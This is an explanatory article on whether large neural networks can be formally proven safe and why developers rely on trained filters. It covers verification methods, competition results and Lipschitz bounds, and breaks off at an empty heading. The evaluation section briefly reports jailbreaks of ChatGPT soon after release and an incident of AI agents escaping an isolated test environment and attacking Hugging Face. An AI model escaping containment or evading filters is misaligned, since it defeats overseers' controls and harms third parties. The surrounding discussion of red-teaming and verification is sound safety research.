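# Can large neural networks be proven safe, and why do developers rely on filters?

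## What is a safety guarantee, and how does it differ from a filter?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data rather than on rules written by a programmer. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, are the best-known kind. Developers have two ways to support a claim that such a system is safe. They can look for a *guarantee*, which is a proven statement that a specific system meets a precise requirement on a specified set of inputs, under stated assumptions. Or they can put a *filter* around the system, usually a second trained network that blocks or flags harmful prompts and outputs, and test the combination as thoroughly as they can.

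Guarantees come from formal verification, a field much older than today's networks. Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a short program for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. He established one fact for each instruction and then combined the facts. Proofs about software, including neural networks, still follow that pattern.

### How a network computes

Each node in a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by constants, adds up the results and adds one more constant. Training sets these constants, which are called the network's *weights* or parameters. The sum then usually goes through a simple nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number unchanged. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a small network as an example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1),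 which turns an input of 3 into 7 and an input of −2 into 0. Real networks arrange many nodes in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The nonlinear functions allow a large enough network to approximate any continuous function, because without them any number of layers would be equivalent to a single round of multiplying and adding.

In a classifier, the last layer has one node for each possible label, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A language model works in much the same way, except that its labels are *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that make up text. One run of the network on a prompt yields a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It stops when it draws a special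 end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, write as

$$\mu_p(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_M(t_i \mid p \cdot t_1 \cdots t_{i-1})$$

where p is the prompt, s is the response and t₁ to tₙ are its tokens. If a response has three tokens (end marker included) with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the model produces it 36% of the time.

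A single prompt can produce many different responses, most of which no tester will ever see. If a prompt leads to a harmful reply once in ten thousand draws on average, a tester who samples 300 replies has about a 97% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

### Specifications and verifiers

Proving something about a network requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Albarghouthi writes specifications as two conditions, one that picks out inputs and one that the outputs for those inputs must satisfy. For example, a specification for an image classifier might be that if every pixel of a new image is within 0.1 of the matching pixel in a particular photograph (on a scale from 0 to 1), the classifier gives both images the same label. An input that meets the first condition but whose output breaks the second is a *counterexample*, and one is enough to show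 that the network does not meet the specification.

A specification need not describe the whole task. Nobody has a formula for recognising a cat, which is why people train networks to do it, but it is easy to specify that a classifier's label should stay the same when an image's brightness changes slightly. A classifier can meet this specification and still be wrong, for example if it labels a cat a dog at every nearby brightness.

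The one-line network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) shows how a finite argument can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose the specification is that its output never exceeds 3 when x is between 0 and 1. Tests at 0, 0.5 and 1 give 1, 2 and 3, but they don't check any other input. A proof can use the fact that neither step of the calculation turns a larger input into a smaller output, so the largest output occurs at x = 1, where it is 3. That number is a *certificate*, the number or proof object that a method outputs to establish a guarantee.

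For larger networks, a program called a *verifier* does this work. It tries to prove that the system meets the specification or to find a counterexample, but it may run out of time. Researchers compare verifiers in an annual contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each task consists of a specification, a network and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

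The scoring reflects how much the field cares about soundness. A *sound* verifier never declares a false property proven, and a *complete* one settles every property it accepts if given enough time. A verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless, so people want both. PyRAT, which came third in 2025, is described as both sound and complete for networks built from ReLUs, though settling a property can take far longer than the contest allows. A verifier that is sound in theory can still let a false proof through because of a bug in its code, which is why *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides a set of test problems for verifiers.

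### The four parts of a guarantee

To understand what a guarantee proves, readers need to know which system it covers, which property it establishes, which inputs it applies to and how strong it is.

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table that, according to *Reluplex* (2017), needed more than two gigabytes of memory. A set of 45 small networks can replace the table, each with five inputs, five possible advisories and 300 neurons. The networks should never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards the unmanned one. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) gives verification results for four of the networks, and the verifiers proved this property for the one labelled N₃,₈. The object of this guarantee is that network,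 the property is the absence of a false all-clear, the inputs are all the combinations of distance, angle and speed that fit the description, and the strength is that the property holds for every one of those inputs.

If we shrink the set of inputs to one exact combination of distance, angle and speed, and leave the other three parts alone, the guarantee is still true but almost worthless. Establishing it takes a single run of the network, and it doesn't cover an intruder a few feet further off. Yet someone summarizing it carelessly could still describe it in the same words as the original guarantee, as a proof that the network gives no false all-clear.

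A guarantee must be just as careful to specify the object it covers. In the same set of results, networks N₁,₇ and N₁,₈ violate the property, although they were designed for the same job as the others and with the same architecture. A single network can also exist in more than one version. Verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed copy rounds its numbers, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) constructs networks for which this difference misleads every sound verifier known to its authors. The object can also be larger than a network. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verifies simplified avoidance systems as a whole, so its result covers near-collisions in a model of flight, not just the advice a network gives. The object can also be smaller, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*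 (2025) includes guarantees that cover only some modules of an AI system.

The two main kinds of safety guarantee are a proof that covers all inputs and a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper arguing that safety-critical AI should carry guarantees, allows either. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead computes a lower bound on the probability of a harmful output for one fixed prompt. A high value shows that the model is dangerous on that prompt, but a low value cannot show that it is safe, because the true probability may be much higher.

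Wadhwa and colleagues bound the probability that a model's randomly drawn response to one prompt breaks a rule. To cover many prompts, they draw prompts at random from a fixed collection and attach a 95% confidence level to the result. That result doesn't cover new prompts written by an attacker, because they aren't drawn from the collection. The guarantees also hold only for the weights they examined, for one setting of the randomness, and for short responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens in their experiments.

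The four parts rest on assumptions that the proof cannot establish. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, list them: the verifier is sound, the mathematical theory it works in is free of contradiction, the formal definition of safety captures what people mean by the word, and the system in the proof matches the system in use. An adversary will probe the last assumption hardest because the deployed system is the one he has access to.

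### What kinds of property can people state?

The properties in this literature fall into six kinds, which run roughly from the arithmetic of the network outwards to the world.

- Stability under small input changes: an image classifier keeps its label when each pixel moves by at most 0.1.
- Output range: when a slow intruder is more than 55,947 feet from a fast aircraft, the avoidance network's score for "no turn" stays below 1,500.
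- Bounded influence of a training example: adding one person's record to the training data barely changes the odds of any result. *VaultGemma* (2025) is a language model trained under a guarantee of this type.
- Probability of a forbidden output: a model's response to a given prompt contains one of 3,294 listed email addresses with probability at most 1%.
- Limits on what a surrounding system may do: a program running inside an isolated environment never gets out of it.
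- Absence of harm in the world: an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly injure a person.

Bounded influence has an exact form, which comes from the field of differential privacy. Let P be the distribution of trained models when a secret is in the training data, and Q the distribution when a mask replaces it. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) asks that, for every set S of possible results,

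$$\Pr_P[S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr_Q[S] + \delta$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ close to zero, the secret can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. This guarantee protects the person whose secret it is, but it doesn't stop the model from helping someone build a weapon, because the knowledge needed may be spread across thousands of documents.

A bound on forbidden outputs requires an *oracle*, a procedure that labels each output as acceptable or forbidden and so stands in for a definition of harm. For email addresses, the oracle can search a list. For toxic language, Wadhwa and colleagues use Detoxify, a trained classifier, and count a response as a violation when its score reaches 0.5. The resulting bound is rigorous, but it only limits how often Detoxify flags a response. The violations it counts include harmless sentences that Detoxify flags by mistake and omit insults that it misses.

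Limits on a surrounding system avoid much of this difficulty because they concern plain facts about a computer, such as whether a program opened a connection to an outside server. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical study of such controls, finds that they can be enforced exactly when the guard sees every action and can stop it in time. Guaranteeing the absence of harm in the world is much harder. It requires a formal account of harm, which nobody has in general, and a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect everything around it.

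In the verification literature, a safety property is any requirement that some specified bad thing never happens, where a violation would occur at an identifiable moment. A proof of a "safety property" may therefore concern something the public would not call safety, such as a rule about turning left. Dalrymple and colleagues note that they use "safety" more broadly, for the most important requirements on an AI system's behaviour.

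### What a filter offers instead

Filter developers start from the harm they want to block and don't use the formula. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how developers generate many artificial examples from written rules about harmful and permitted content, then train one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Each of its training examples is an exchange between a user and an assistant, labelled 1 if it contains harmful content that calls for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The system's simplest component takes numbers from inside the guarded model as it writes and converts their weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system sends the exchange to a check that uses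 more computation.

A filter of this sort is therefore also a neural network. The written rules shape its training data, but the finished filter contains no specification that a verifier could read. It treats content as harmful when its trained weights produce a high score.

Trust in a filter comes from *red-teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of it. Their eight target questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No attack got their final system to answer all eight in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

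For this result, the object is a complete production system, far more than most proofs cover, and the property is close to what the public fears. However, the inputs are only the attacks that people happened to try, and the strength is a good record, with no bound on the chance that the next attack succeeds. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of filters in general, arguing that red-teaming rules out only the attacks that someone tried. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary software in 1970, observing that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

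Tests are still useful. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate on similar roads is probably below one in a million miles. This inference works because tomorrow's roads resemble the ones in the test, but it fails when somebody deliberately searches for failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated environment that the company had tested and validated. According to Kang and Kim, the agents chained several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and about 700 of the agents then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

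A proof over all inputs would close that gap, if anyone could prove the right property for a network of the right size. The aircraft networks have about 13,000 parameters each, according to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022). The language models that Wadhwa and colleagues examine have between 4 and 70 billion, roughly 300,000 to 5 million times as many. Which of the six kinds of property can people prove for networks that large, and which of them matter for safety?

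## How are properties of a trained network proven, and how large a network can be handled?

Verifiers have had the most success proving that a network's output is stable under small input changes or stays within given limits. Both kinds of proof require calculating how far the output can move when the inputs can lie anywhere in a given region. Fast methods overestimate this movement, while exact methods can run for days.

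A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how the methods work:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the specification is that y is never negative. A person can check this by hand, because the network simplifies to y = 2x₂ when x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and to y = x₁ + x₂ otherwise. The output therefore ranges from 0 to 2, and the specification holds. A verifier has to reach the same conclusion by a routine that also works on networks no person could simplify.

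### Interval and linear bounds

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one step at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves that range unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU raises the lower limit to 0. Subtracting the second range from the first puts y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is sound, because y never leaves it, but it doesn't prove that y is never negative.

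The error comes from combining two extremes that cannot occur together. The first term is 0 only when both inputs are 0, but the second is 1 only when x₁ is 1. Interval arithmetic does not track that the two terms share their inputs, and in a deep network it loses this kind of information at every layer.

Albarghouthi describes richer shapes that keep some of the links between terms, such as zonotopes, which are boxes skewed along a list of directions. A longer list gives a tighter shape but takes more computation, so verifiers often cap its length. Albarghouthi says such methods can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice. In theory, when intervals fail on a network, they can succeed on another network that behaves almost identically, but the known way of constructing that network probably takes exponential effort.

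*Linear relaxation* keeps formulas where interval arithmetic keeps only numbers. CROWN, a widely used version that dates from 2018, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first ReLU passes it through and needs no lines. The second ReLU receives a number between −1 and 1, and it could be on or off. Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises to 1, so it lies below the straight line that joins its two ends, which is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Subtracting this line instead of the ReLU gives

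$$y \ge (x_1 + x_2) - \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} = \frac{x_1}{2} + \frac{3x_2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.5 when both inputs are 0. Keeping the formula halved the error, but the proof still fails.

Adjusting the lines can often tighten linear bounds. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU's graph, and an extension called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best final bound. Changing the lower line doesn't help here, because the ReLU enters with a minus sign and the lower bound on y therefore depends only on the line above the graph. That line is already as tight as a straight line can be.

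### Branch and bound

The remaining error arises because the second ReLU could be either on or off. A verifier can remove this error by checking each case separately. If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, the ReLU passes it through and the formula becomes y = 2x₂, which is never negative. If x₁ − x₂ is below 0, the ReLU outputs 0 and the formula becomes y = x₁ + x₂, which is also never negative. The two cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

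The formulas are still needed after the split. In the first case, interval arithmetic alone would again subtract 1 from 0 and fail, because x₁ cancels only when the formulas are used.

Verifiers apply the same idea repeatedly in a procedure called *branch and bound*. They compute bounds, split an undecided ReLU into its on and off cases, compute new bounds for each case, and drop any case in which the bounds prove the property. Dropping cases early is essential because each undecided ReLU can double their number. Ten undecided ReLUs allow up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

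A verifier can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs, for example by cutting the square of inputs into smaller squares. This works well when the network has few inputs and the property holds by some margin. In the example, the margin is zero. On a small square of side h touching the point where both inputs are 0, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −h, which gets closer to 0 with every cut but never reaches it. For a small colour image with 3,072 input numbers, halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

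The number of undecided ReLUs depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. On the input square, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) always equals 1 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), but this substitution turns one undecided ReLU into three. The Relusplitter benchmark uses this effect to rewrite networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. In the 2026 verification competition, the two best tools still solved all 120 of its instances, but the third-placed tool, PyRAT, solved only 94.

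### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

The 2017 paper *Reluplex* made the ACAS Xu networks the field's standard test and introduced a solver of the same name. It is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. To prove that an output y is never negative, a user runs the solver to search for inputs that make y negative. If the solver shows that there are none, the property holds.

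Most of a network suits this approach, because weighted sums are linear and standard algorithms handle linear conditions quickly. The ReLUs are harder because each one adds an either-or condition, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that these conditions make the number of possibilities grow exponentially. Reluplex solves the linear conditions right away but delays the either-or choices for as long as it can. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex as its verifier, says this often lets Reluplex ignore many of the ReLUs.

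The two-input network shows roughly how this works. Suppose a user asks for inputs that make y equal −0.1 or less. The solver treats the output of the second ReLU as a separate number r and at first requires only that r is not negative. Setting both inputs to 0 and r to 0.1 satisfies every linear condition but not the ReLU, which outputs 0 when its input is 0. The solver tries to fix this by changing r or the inputs, and if repairs keep failing, it checks the ReLU's on and off cases separately. Neither case allows y to be −0.1 or less, so no such inputs exist.

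*Reluplex* reports that its solver could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could, but each ACAS Xu network has only 300 ReLUs in six layers. The benchmark has ten properties. Verifiers check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original run times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished.

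Three tools solved all 186 instances in the 2026 competition, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. PyRAT needed between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 instances. Part of the improvement since 2017 comes from faster hardware, but much of it comes from combining linear bounds with branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 properties.

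### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools, up from seven in Kaulen and colleagues' results a year earlier. The organizers ran most of them on rented machines with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and one 24 GB graphics card. Time limits were short, such as 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers and 100 seconds for vision transformers. A new specification language let users state properties that compare several runs of a network, or several networks.

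α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card, won in both years. In 2026 it solved 94% of the main track's instances (3,164 of 3,373), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92% and had no incorrect results. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, a coding agent.

The 94% needs some care. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and 1,080 of its instances, almost a third, concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Without them, the winner's share falls to 91%. It also varies a good deal between benchmarks:

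| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Instances | α,β-CROWN: proofs | α,β-CROWN: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
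| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. Some properties allow a change to a single pixel, and others allow changes to all 150,528 input numbers. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many ReLUs stay undecided over the region in question. A small enough region leaves most of them decided, even in a very large network. The lattice networks are another example, with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs and many weights equal to zero.

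The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGGNet16, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of their 200 instances. Transformers are the type of network behind language models. The designers simplified these for verification, using two or three layers and replacing a standard component with one that is easier to bound. The networks label only about 60% of images correctly. Under the specification, each pixel value could change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The designers removed instances that were too easy to prove or had a counterexample they could find.

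Another tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 instances. Nobody has confirmed this, and there is reason to doubt it. Almost none of the instances has a known counterexample that could expose a false proof, and the organizers penalized ACT for ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

Developers can make verification easier by computing bounds on a network's outputs during training and rewarding the network when the bounds are tight. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, contributed a benchmark of six image classifiers trained this way. The strongest result for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, is a network that labels 83.5% of the images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct for 66.0% of the images when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. With changes of up to 8/255, the accuracy of the same architecture falls to 57.2% and the proven share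 to 35.5%. Training for provability therefore lowers accuracy substantially, since ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of these images correctly.

Proofs for these networks can still take too long. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The competition used 60 properties from this collection, many chosen because they were hard, and the best tool settled 38 of the 60.

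Even the smallest language model that Wadhwa and colleagues examined is about 29 times as large as VGGNet16. It is more than 50,000 times as large as the vision transformers, which are probably the more relevant comparison. The proofs for image classifiers also cover small regions around individual photographs, while a language model's users can type anything.

### The gap between real numbers and computer arithmetic

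Rounding can make a program violate a property that was correctly proven for its network. Suppose the specification of the two-input network is changed slightly to require that y be greater than 0 whenever x₂ is greater than 0. This is true in real arithmetic, and a verifier could prove it. But when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 10⁻²⁰, standard double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, rounds both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to exactly 1, and the network outputs 0.

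The rounding also depends on the order in which a machine adds numbers, so two copies of a network can give slightly different outputs. This has made it hard for the competition to check counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that broke the specification only within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed version.

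In 2026 the organizers tightened the rule. The input in a counterexample must meet the specification exactly, and a fixed version of a standard program computes the output. If the output then violates the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof. The results for an adaptive cruise controller seem to contain such a case. α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, which covers all 50 instances, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each got credit for 17 counterexamples. At least one instance must therefore count as proven for one tool and refuted for another.

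Rounding affects the verifier's own calculations too. *Reluplex* lists floating-point arithmetic among the choices that made its solver fast. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, checked a solver's approximate answers in a preliminary run on small artificial examples. In 230 of 60,154 cases, some input could reach a value above the supposed upper bound, so relying on that bound would have produced a false certificate. Ataei corrects for this with a slightly looser bound that stays valid however inaccurate the solver's answer is.

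The organizers also can't check a verifier's claimed proof as quickly as they can check a counterexample, which only requires running the network on it once. For most instances, they discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Why attention is hard to bound

In a transformer, tokens exchange information through *attention heads*. A head computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. To update a token, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of each token it has access to, which gives one score per token. The *softmax* function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

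A ReLU acts on a single number, but an attention score multiplies two numbers that can both change. Suppose part of a query is 1 + u and the matching part of a key is 1 + v, where u and v each lie between −ρ and ρ. Their product is 1 + u + v + uv. If ρ is 0.01, the linear part u + v can reach 0.02, while uv cannot exceed 0.0001. A method that keeps u + v as a formula and uses a range only for uv makes an error of at most about ρ². A method that keeps only a range for the whole product drops its dependence on u, so if u appears again later with the opposite sign, the two terms cannot cancel and the error is proportional to ρ.

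Ataei uses this difference to grade certificates for attention. A *first-order* certificate overstates the worst case by an amount proportional to ρ. The output's true movement is also proportional to ρ, so the overstatement remains a fixed share of that movement however small the change is. A *second-order* certificate's overstatement is proportional to ρ², so halving the change cuts the overstatement to a quarter, and its share of the true movement shrinks towards zero as the change gets smaller.

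Ataei constructs a second-order certificate that bounds all the scores, weights and values of an attention head together. The method is a form of conic programming, which extends linear programming to allow certain curved constraints, including one that represents the exponential in softmax. The main obstacle is the product of a changing query with the keys, not softmax. Ataei proves that this product makes the exact worst case NP-hard to find when each number in the tokens varies within its own range. A computer can find the exact worst case efficiently if the query is fixed or if the tokens can change only through a list of permitted substitutions.

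He tested the certificates on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using five short prompts. Every token that a head reads could move in any direction by a set percentage of its length. The table gives the median overstatement for a token that sees five tokens, as a percentage of the distance the head's output can actually move:

| Change to each token | Intervals | CROWN | First-order certificate | Second-order certificate |
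|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 20.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 910% | 18.6% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 1,530% | 63.6% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

Interval bounds are useless here. CROWN does well for the smallest changes, and its error also shrinks at about the second-order rate, but that error starts much larger. The second-order certificate was tighter than CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons, but it is far slower. CROWN takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head, while the second-order certificate takes a median of 22 seconds with five tokens of input and 382 seconds with thirteen. At 382 seconds per head, certifying all 144 heads for a single position in a prompt would take about 15 hours.

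The changes in the table are also very small. Ataei estimates that the second-order advantage applies fully only to changes of less than about 0.4% of a token's length. Replacing one word with another usually moves a token much further. Changes of 1% put 94% of the cases in a range where every method he tested on artificial heads gave loose bounds.

Certifying a whole model is harder still, because each certificate covers one head and GPT-2 small passes its tokens through twelve blocks of heads and other operations. Methods like CROWN bound each operation separately and add up the worst cases, even when no input produces them all at once. The same mistake gave −1 for the two-input network. Ataei shows that bounding each coordinate separately in the variance calculation of one of GPT-2's normalization steps overstates the curved part of the result 767-fold. He predicts a median overstatement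 of 140-fold for the curved part of an entire block, and CROWN's measured bounds were even looser. He leaves certificates that cover several blocks to future work.

### Sentences as points in space

Changing an image's pixels slightly still leaves an image, but the words in a sentence can't be changed by such small amounts. Researchers therefore often work with a sentence's *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from it, and prove that a classifier gives every embedding in a region the same label.

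The sentence classifiers in the competition come from the safeNLP benchmark, which Marco Casadio and colleagues proposed. One classifier recognizes when people ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognizes medical questions that a chatbot should handle carefully. For each sentence, the researchers generate variants by changing its characters, words or phrasing. They use a model called Sentence-BERT to turn every variant into an embedding, reduce each embedding to 30 numbers, and find the smallest box that contains all the reduced embeddings. The specification requires the classifier to give every point in the box the same label.

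α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances. It proved 418 of them and found counterexamples to 662. However, a counterexample here is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and the variants that define it may occupy only a tiny part of the space inside. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions of numbers and actual sentences the *embedding gap*.

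Someone may also phrase the same question in a way that lands outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A larger box would cover more phrasings, but it would also include more points that match no sentence or that match sentences with a different meaning, so the proof would fail more often. The proof covers only the small classifier and takes the output of Sentence-BERT, a far larger network, as given.

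The benchmark's designers suggest that verified classifiers could filter inputs before they reach a larger model. The guarantee would hold only for embeddings inside the boxes, so an attacker could look for a harmful request whose embedding lies outside them.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

These methods all treat a network as a long calculation and don't use any understanding of how it solves its task. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues used such an understanding in their proofs, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network has learned from its weights. The researchers trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on how often the transformers are right. Each bound covers every possible list, not just those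 close to one example.

The simplest proof is to run the transformer on every list and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof grows quickly with the length of the lists. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, there are about 16.8 million lists, and each further position multiplies the total by 64.

Understanding the algorithm allows a shorter proof. These transformers give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most. A proof can therefore check how strongly the largest number outweighs the others and how much error the attention on the rest can cause, without going through every list. The researchers compared 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model and generally guaranteed a lower accuracy than the model actually had. When the explanation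 matched the model more closely, the guarantee came closer to the true accuracy.

The main obstacle was the unexplained part of the weights, which looks like random noise and mostly cancels out when the model runs. A short proof cannot show that it cancels, so the proof has to allow for the worst case in each piece, and the errors build up from one step to the next. A larger model has more steps and many more weights that nobody can yet explain.

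## What do spectral and other sensitivity bounds guarantee?

Another way to prove that a prediction is stable takes much less computation. It uses a single number for the whole network, the *Lipschitz constant* L, which is the most that the output can move for each unit that the input moves. If L is 3, moving the input by 0.1 can never move the output by more than 0.3. Anyone who knows L, or an upper bound on it, can certify a prediction by running the network once, without the case-splitting of branch and bound. However, it is hard to find a bound small enough to be useful.

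### From one layer to a whole network

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants. The constants cancel when we compare two inputs, so the layer's sensitivity depends only on the matrix. The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first of two numbers by 2 and the second by 0.5 turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 0.5). It stretches no vector by more than a factor of 2, so its spectral norm is 2. The spectral norm of any matrix equals its largest singular value, which standard routines can compute.

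ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Suppose a network has a layer with norm 2, then a ReLU, then a layer with norm 1.5. A change of length d in the input grows to at most 2d after the first layer, does not grow at the ReLU, and reaches at most 1.5 × 2d = 3d after the second layer. The same argument works for any number of layers, so a network F with weight matrices W₁ to W_K satisfies

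$$\mathrm{Lip}(F) \le \lVert W_1 \rVert \times \lVert W_2 \rVert \times \cdots \times \lVert W_K \rVert$$

A classifier changes its label when another score overtakes the top one. Suppose the input moves by a distance d, so that the list of scores moves by at most L × d. The gap between the top two scores shrinks fastest when all of this movement goes into lowering the first score and raising the second by the same amount a. That movement has length √2 × a, so a is at most L × d/√2, and the gap shrinks by at most 2a = √2 × L × d. The label therefore cannot change at any distance smaller than

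$$r = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the top two scores. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, derive this certified radius and extend it to other ways of measuring distance. For the two-layer network, L is at most 3. If the gap is 0.6, the radius is 0.6/(1.414 × 3), or about 0.14.

### Why the bound grows so quickly

The product of the norms overestimates a network's sensitivity when the layers don't all stretch the same change by their maximum factors. Suppose the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 0.5, and the second multiplies them by 0.4 and 1.5. The norms are again 2 and 1.5, so their product is 3, but the whole network multiplies the first input by at most 0.8 and the second by at most 0.75. Its true Lipschitz constant is 0.8, which would give a radius of 0.53 instead of 0.14.

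This error compounds with depth. If a network has 24 layers, each with norm 3, the product of the norms is 3²⁴, or about 2.8 × 10¹¹. A gap of 0.6 then gives a radius of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹². That is less than the smallest change ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can make to a number near 1, so the certificate is correct but doesn't restrict attackers in practice.

Calculating the exact constant is computationally hard. Some methods tighten the product, for example by checking how well the most stretched directions of neighbouring layers line up. Others bound the sensitivity only near one input, which gives better radii but must be recalculated for each input. Luo and colleagues also describe CLEVER, which estimates local sensitivity from a sample of points. Its estimates can be accurate, but they aren't guarantees, because the sample may miss the steepest point.

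Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. Dividing every score by L gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it also divides the gap by L, so the radius stays the same. To get a useful certificate, developers have to train the network to have both a large gap and low sensitivity.

### Networks built to have a small constant

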